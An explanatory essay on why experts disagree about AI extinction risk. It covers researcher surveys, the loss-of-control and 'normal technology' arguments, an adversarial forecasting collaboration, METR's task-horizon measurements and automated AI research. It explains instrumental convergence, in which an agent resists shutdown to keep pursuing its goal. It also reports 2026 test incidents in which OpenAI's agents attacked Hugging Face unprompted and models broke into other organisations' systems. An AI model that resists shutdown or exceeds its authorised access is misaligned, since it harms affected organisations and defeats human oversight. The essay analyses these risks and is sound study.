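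Researchers agree more about responsibility and regulation than about speed. Two-thirds of researchers in the UCL survey thought the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, and almost all thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. A majority also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. In Pew's survey, a majority of experts worried more about too little regulation than too much. Researchers can agree on these points while disagreeing about extinction, because someone who thinks that risk is negligible may still want companies to pay for the harm they cause.

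### Is the AI Impacts survey biased?

The AI Impacts surveys have attracted more criticism than the others, partly because journalists quote them so often. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to their questions and to their links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and increasingly treats AI as a threat on par with nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

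In the *FAQ*, Grace replies that her team had no need to please its funders, because money for such work was easy to find. Much of the team's funding went to the respondents, to persuade people with no strong opinion to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Most importantly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to fill in a long survey to promote a view on it.

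Most of this is convincing. The argument about funders is the weakest, because a funder doesn't have to ask for a particular result. It can support researchers who already find extinction an interesting question. The comparison with people who had thought little about AI is much stronger, but it applies to 2023, when more people responded. A median is also a blunt measure here. As the apparent doubling in 2024 shows, it can stay at a round number while many individual answers change.

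Grace's team found some bias in who responded. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who did their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was higher. These biases work in opposite directions, and women made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so the effect on the results should be small.

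Non-response could still matter, because 90% of those invited in 2024 didn't reply. Suppose they were only half as likely as the respondents to give extinction at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone invited would then be

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 25.5% ≈ 28%.

That is much lower than 51%, but it would still mean more than a quarter of researchers consider the risk substantial. For the share to be as low as 10%, almost everyone who didn't reply would have to put the risk below 10%, even though half of those who replied put it at 10% or more. That seems very unlikely.

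Grace criticises the UCL survey in turn. She notes that a much smaller share of the people invited ended up in its results, and that O'Donovan and colleagues don't appear to report any attempt to measure non-response bias and left out 20% of the completed surveys. They explain that they kept only surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, and acknowledge that people interested in such questions may not be typical of AI researchers. The AI Impacts survey is more careful on these points. But a better sample wouldn't answer O'Donovan's objection that asking for a percentage forces people who have no idea to produce a number, which then looks the same as one from someone who has studied the subject for years.

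Grace concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and that nobody knows what kind of disaster they have in mind. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments, and she sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of their estimates. So it is misleading to say that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction, because many may be thinking of a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

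### Interests and inside knowledge

Researchers on every side have reasons to overstate or understate the danger. People at AI companies often own shares whose value could fall if governments restrict AI, which may help explain why industry researchers in the UCL survey were more likely to think the public worries too much. But a warning that a product could overpower humanity implies that the product is extremely powerful, which may impress investors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

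Researchers outside companies have interests too. Safety organisations get much of their money from donors who worry about extinction. Academics who study discrimination or misinformation compete with safety researchers for grants and attention, so they have a reason to call extinction risk a distraction. A mathematician who has never worked on either subject has less at stake, but may also know less about them. These interests are a good reason to check someone's evidence, but they don't show that the person is wrong.

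Access to unreleased systems could justify some of the disagreement. Employees of leading developers see new models months before anyone else and may know about failures their companies haven't published. An academic who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 may have been judging AI mainly by products that insiders already considered old. If the insiders' concern comes from what they have seen, outsiders should move towards their view as the evidence comes out. Some of it came out in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic described how their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

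But early access is limited evidence. Insiders who have seen next year's model still can't know how a much more capable system will behave in 2040, or whether governments will have learned to control it by then. They also work with colleagues who share their assumptions, and confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from checking what insiders have seen. Even insiders with the same kind of access disagree, with estimates ranging from just over 10% to Irving's 50%.

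A fair test would use questions that resolve soon. Researchers with and without access to unreleased models could forecast what next year's models will do and how often they will escape their limits. If those with access were much more accurate, their views on the next few years would deserve extra weight. AI Impacts could also repeat its questions with enough employees of the leading developers to report their answers separately. All three large surveys took place before the incidents of July 2026, so they can't show whether those events changed researchers' minds.

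## Why do experts disagree about longer-term risks?

Experts disagree about longer-term risks mainly because they differ on how fast AI will surpass people and whether people could recover from a serious failure. They argue much less about what today's systems can do. The two most influential positions are that people may soon lose control of AI, and that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

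### The loss-of-control argument

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known people to warn about loss of control. Versions of the argument differ, but most have these steps:

1. AI capabilities are growing fast, and systems may soon surpass people at most cognitive work.
2. Developers can't yet reliably give a system the goals they intend, or check which goals it has.
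3. Whatever its goal, a capable system has reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help it to achieve almost anything.
4. Companies and countries are competing, so they are tempted to deploy systems before solving these problems.
5. Therefore, people may lose control of systems more capable than themselves and be unable to regain it.

Researchers call the claim about resources and shutdown "instrumental convergence". For example, if a company tells an agent to earn as much as possible from its investments, the agent has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't earn anything once it's off. This holds even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

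Academics, AI companies and governments now all discuss loss of control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues note in *Reframing AI loss of control* (2026), but the term can cover very different events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines it as models exceeding their authorised limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. By that definition, a loss of control could be brief and affect only one company, whereas the argument above is about a much larger loss of control that may be permanent.

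Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the most prominent critics of concerns about longer-term risks. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) breaks down the reasoning he gave in a podcast interview. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody gains a lasting lead. He also expects countermeasures to appear, as they did with earlier technologies. An AI that tried to manipulate someone, for example, would first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. If he is right, developers don't have to solve the whole problem of control in advance, because each system will be only slightly more capable than one they have already learned to manage.

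Koçak and colleagues contrast this with the view of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers catastrophe almost certain. Yampolskiy points out that people can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction. Spam filters improved over the years because their failures were survivable. He compares guaranteeing permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

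This is a good reason not to rely on trial and error, but it doesn't show that the first serious failure would be fatal. Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard. Nobody can guarantee that a nuclear power station will never fail, yet engineers have made serious accidents rare. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some support for both men's views. OpenAI was slow to trace the attack to its own agents, but it then regained control.

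### AI as Normal Technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They don't think AI is unimportant. As Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they compare it to electricity, the car and the internet. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

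1. A new AI method affects society only after companies build products with it and people adopt them.
2. Each stage takes time, because firms have to reorganise their work, and laws and social norms may have to change too.
3. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes could endanger people.
4. Therefore, AI's effects will probably unfold over decades, which gives institutions time to notice problems and build defences.

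A legal scholar's review in Jotwell uses law firms to illustrate the stages. Creating a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading most law firms to use it is diffusion. The reviewer reports that Narayanan and Kapoor classify most recent progress in generative AI as invention.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly applies better to jobs than to crime. A hospital may need years to approve an AI system, but a criminal who wants to attack the hospital needs nobody's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* and base their views on misuse on resilience instead, meaning many defences spread across society. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands and fails if its single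 chokepoint does. But they don't claim that institutions are already ready, and they warn that governments must invest heavily in resilience now or be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

The main rival to this view is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then quickly surpasses people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by the scenario's supporters at the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first giving it the right goals. Public First's survey provides some evidence against slow adoption. Many of the public servants surveyed already used AI without their manager's knowledge, so staff may adopt a tool long before their institution approves it.

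A more serious problem is that AI could become dangerous before anyone outside the developer uses it. A system that automates AI research needs only one user, the company that built it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that automating AI research won't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove outside bottlenecks such as the need for real-world data. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Their argument is fairly convincing for offices and public services, where the people who adopt AI can slow it down, but much less convincing inside the leading laboratories.

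### Doubts about current methods

Other experts doubt that today's methods can produce general intelligence. LeCun argues that language models learn mostly from text and don't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that these models remain unreliable in unfamiliar situations and that developers need to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

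One objection is that developers can change their methods. They already add tools, memory and training by trial and error to their language models, and a company whose methods stopped producing progress would look for others. Systems can also cause serious harm without general intelligence, as the July attack showed. Doubters can answer that replacing a method may take decades, and that a system which fails in unfamiliar situations is unlikely to outwit everyone who tries to stop it.

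If the doubters are right, institutions have more time, but they will still face the problem of control. LeCun, one of the doubters, expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. If it comes from a new method, much of today's research on controlling language models might not apply.

### Are the less worried experts less informed?

Severin Field ran his survey to find out why Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% while LeCun puts it near zero. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% took part. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, and most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported Field's work.

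The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems won't have their own goals, that we can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate catastrophic risks. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. But many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

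In Field's survey, respondents who knew less about AI safety were less worried. For example, Field asked how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

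Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The 15% who trusted the off switch were about four people.

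Causation could also run the other way, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. Or something else could produce both, as when a student picks up vocabulary and worries from friends in AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample know the terms and are very worried, but they also chose to work on safety. The comparison of groups seems to include only seven of them, since all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh. They could still make up almost a third of the people who knew instrumental convergence well. Field could check how much they affect the correlations by recalculating without them.

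An experiment can separate these explanations in a way that a survey taken at one moment can't. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including a passage by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a WIRED article that avoided AGI and existential risk. Concern rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading one passage also teaches people far less than studying the subject.

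In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else. This is also evidence that ignorance isn't the main reason experts disagree.

### When sceptics and worried experts worked together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when sceptics study the subject in depth. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and others who knew AI well. The institute began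 its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held regular video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

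| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
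| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Discussion changed the participants' views very little. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the way governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, not the sceptics' arguments. Both groups could summarise the other's position well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. But the sceptics were probably harder to persuade than most people, because the institute had chosen them from an earlier tournament where they still put the risk of extinction below 1% after months of debate with other participants. The medians also can't represent experts in general, since the institute picked people who disagreed strongly.

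The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the long-term risk as much as possible. To score a crux, they compared a person's estimates with and without the event in question. If *U* is an existential catastrophe and *C* is the event, a consistent person's estimates must satisfy

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C* happens) + (1 − P(*C*)) × P(*U* if *C* doesn't happen).

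Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone whose estimate starts at 25% and who thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 25%. A sceptic who thinks a coming test will probably alarm him should therefore already be more alarmed. This helps explain why the researchers found no single question that would settle the dispute.

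One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the participants' estimates, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one. The July 2026 attack came close to such a demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people for new estimates.

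Most of the gap comes from what the groups expect after 2030. Both think AI will surpass people at most cognitive work this century, and they nearly agree about the next thousand years. They disagree about how soon AI will be far better than people at everything, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They also start from different precedents. The sceptics assume the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned participants point out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

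Nobody seems to have repeated the project with new participants, but Koçak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if two guests settled all their others. About 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and language models did most of the sorting, although two people checked the results for 30 speakers. The comparison also covered only whether AI endangers humanity, not what governments should do about it, so it probably understates differences in values.

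### What the two sides agree on

The two camps have since listed 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the magazine Asterisk published in November 2025. Some of the writers had met at a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and found none.

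The writers define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Both camps think AI will remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. They expect AI to do extremely well on most existing tests soon, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

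They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that today's AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They all consider it dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret by having AI improve itself. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that researchers at leading AI companies worry most about automating their own jobs.

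The remaining disagreements are mostly about later years. The three AI 2027 writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two also hope that restrictions on what AI systems can do will limit the damage if those systems have bad goals, while the AI 2027 writers expect such restrictions to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

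The statement reflects only the views of people who wanted to find common ground, and part of it is already out of date. It describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". Eight months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were coordinating an attack that nobody had asked for.

### Facts, burden of proof and values

Experts disagree partly about facts, such as how fast AI improves, how easily people can control it and how quickly firms adopt it. Tests and records can gradually answer these questions. Better evidence should bring reasonable people closer to agreement, though they may interpret it differently at first.

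Experts also disagree about who has to prove what. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side has a star, two don't, and nobody knows about the other three. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every side that could have one would say 4/6. They have the same evidence but treat the unknown sides differently. Likewise, a sceptic may ask for proof that AI will cause a catastrophe and a worried expert may ask for proof that it won't, and neither will find it.

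A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argues that the burden of proof falls on the worried side, because it predicts a break with all of history. Another reader adds that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong. If a catastrophe requires four things to happen and each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the total chance is only about 13%. But the concerned participants argued the opposite in their summary, that survival requires many things to go right. If survival requires four safeguards and each has a 90% chance of working given that the earlier ones worked, the chance that at least one fails is about 34%. Both calculations are correct, so experts can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about which list of steps is realistic.

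Whether the burden of proof should fall more on developers to show that advanced AI is safe enough, or on critics to show that it is dangerous, is partly a question of values. The law places this burden differently depending on which mistake is worse. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, while a prosecutor must prove that a defendant is guilty.

Experts' values also affect which dangers they think deserve attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic who questions how seriously people should take worries about extinction. Someone could agree with Hinton about the probability of extinction and still think governments should first help people whom AI is harming now.

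Two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still want opposite policies if they disagree about whether to count future people, which evidence about AI can't settle. In an invented example, two officials both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%. They agree that a five-year pause in AI development would reduce it to 4.9%, but would also delay medical advances that save four million lives a year, so 20 million more people would die. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an average of eight million of the eight billion people alive today. One official counts only people alive today and opposes the pause. The other also counts the 100 billion people who she thinks would be born later if humanity survives. By her count, the pause would save an average of 100 million more lives, so she supports it.

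People who assign very different probabilities to a catastrophe can also want the same policy. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying are both "too damn high", so they should lead to the same response.

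## What do measurements of AI progress and use tell each side?

People who expect AI to change the world quickly mostly cite tests, in which the best systems now complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. People who expect slower change cite records of how companies and individuals fare when they use AI, which show much less dramatic progress. Most of these figures are probably accurate. The two sides disagree about whether results in real use will soon catch up with results on tests.

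### How long a task can AI complete?

The most quoted measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, so a 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the AI may finish them much sooner.

To calculate it, METR uses over a hundred software tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and times people doing the same work. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results:

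| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The doubling time follows from any two rows:

doubling time = months between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon).

The horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, from 40 minutes for o1 to 720 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 3.4 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found slower growth, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

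The recent estimate is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which gives a doubling time anywhere from 4.8 months down to 2.1. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed how imprecise the figure is. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could hardly determine the upper limit of its abilities. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

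Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and the tasks cover only software. Requiring 80% success shortens Claude Mythos Preview's horizon considerably, to four hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. He also quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score them all, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources.

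These differences matter less if they stay constant. Suppose AI can manage real tasks only a tenth as long as those it manages in METR's tests. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so real work would lag the tests by about ten months if horizons double every three months, or about two years if they double every seven months. The case for slower progress therefore depends on the gap growing.

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber results also support those who expect faster progress. In May 2026, the institute found that the newest models did better on its hacking tasks than the earlier trend implied. These tasks are closer to a real danger than general programming tests are, though a simulated network may lack the alert security staff an attacker would face at a well-run company.

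### What happens to AI on real tasks at OpenAI and Google?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the gap is large and growing. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. By his reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made because some failures came from unclear instructions, impossible tasks or broken tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a task length 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same success rate.

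Part of the difference comes from how the two sources measure time. Naam notes that METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as two hours might take an OpenAI specialist 12 minutes. Even after adjusting for this, the two sources differ by a factor of at least three or four.

His evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. He compares 80% horizons between June and October 2026 and finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly than the forecasts. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives success rates for longer tasks. In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four published rates implies that the length of tasks that agents complete at a given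 success rate roughly quadrupled in seven months. That means it doubled every three to four months, about as fast as METR's recent trend.

Four numbers are weak evidence, and the rise may not be entirely due to better AI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to delegate more suitable ones, success would rise without better AI. If they delegated more ambitious ones, the figures would understate the improvement. The 80% horizon may have grown more slowly because agents often fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing file or a misunderstood request. OpenAI's data therefore support Naam on how far AI's performance on real work lags behind its test results, but they don't clearly show whether the lag is growing.

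### Could AI research speed itself up?

The largest disagreement about speed concerns AI that does AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the main statement of the worry. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and argue that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

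They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years. Better AI in effect gives the company more and faster researchers, who build still better AI, and the cycle repeats. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. If an AI needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is enough to do the work of about 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way, and assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

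More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. The paper's supplement models this as

growth rate of software quality = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*),

where *A* is software quality, *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research labour helps and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* decides the outcome. If *r* is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If it is below 1, progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

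Estimates from three areas of AI research average *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. At those values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress by then would be more than ten times as fast as today. If *λ* were 0.9, each doubling would take about 8% longer than the last, so there would be no explosion.

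The evidence doesn't rule out that slower case. In two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for *r* includes values below 1. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from bigger computers. The calculation also assumes that AI does all of the research, that *r* doesn't fall and that nothing else slows progress.

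Other things could well get in the way. Experiments need computing power, and Chan and colleagues say the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if those needs grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Suitable data may run short, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more. The ninth doubling in the calculation above lasts only about two weeks, so a company couldn't train a new large model from scratch in that time and would have to keep improving an existing one.

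The philosopher Toby Ord examines this kind of delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He finds that the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes is crucial, and that growth that becomes infinite in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. This is only partly reassuring, because growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

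For the loop to sustain itself, each round of improvement must produce a next round at least as large. If a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the gains soon fade and add up to about 20%. Tom Cunningham and his colleagues, economists whose work the paper cites, set the threshold at the point where AI can keep accelerating progress without more staff, computing power for training or other outside inputs. Productivity gains haven't reached that threshold, though Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close.

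The paper is careful and acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Several of its authors work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know the work firsthand but also have a stake in it.

### How much faster are the companies moving?

According to Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI did 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only in broad terms. The company chose the definition and used its own models to rate the work. AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

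METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures speed more directly. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and included unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power wasn't the cause.

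METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By METR's central estimates, Anthropic is improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and would be improving about 1.2 times as fast without AI's extra help. Both numbers are very uncertain, and METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, Naam reports. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

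Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His explanation is plausible, since a detailed account would help competitors, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

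Progress at OpenAI seems steadier. Its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch reports for the whole frontier since late 2024. The two versions of the index may not match exactly, but if AI were already doubling the speed of research everywhere, the difference should be larger.

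Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence. People may misjudge their own gains, and a team that writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. In METR's separate survey of technical workers, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR (2026) suggests this may be because they knew how often people overestimate the effect.

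AI working alone has achieved much less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. People had already made the process 33 times faster. The best two models gained another 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimates that human experts spend about $2,500 for each further 1%. Developers have since released stronger models, but the result is consistent with METR's finding that people at Anthropic still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

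### Have firms and novices changed as fast?

The Census Bureau's business survey is the best-known measure of AI adoption by American companies. On one of its questions, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, while METR's 50% time horizon rose several-fold over a similar period. At half a percentage point a month, adoption would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms.

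That comparison is a little unfair, because a share can't exceed 100% and so can't keep doubling. New technologies also tend to spread slowly at first, then faster. The survey counts firms rather than how much they use AI, so a firm that drafts the occasional advert with a chatbot may count the same as one that has given most of its programming to agents. Staff may also use AI without telling their managers, as many public servants do. The Census figures are good evidence that most firms haven't reorganised around AI, but they provide little evidence about danger, which can come from a single developer or a small group of criminals.

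A randomised biology trial bears more directly on misuse. Researchers gave some of the 153 novices in the trial AI systems from mid-2025 to help with laboratory work, and found no significant effect on the main outcome. Many people would have expected an effect because models had been doing very well on written biology questions, but answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out.

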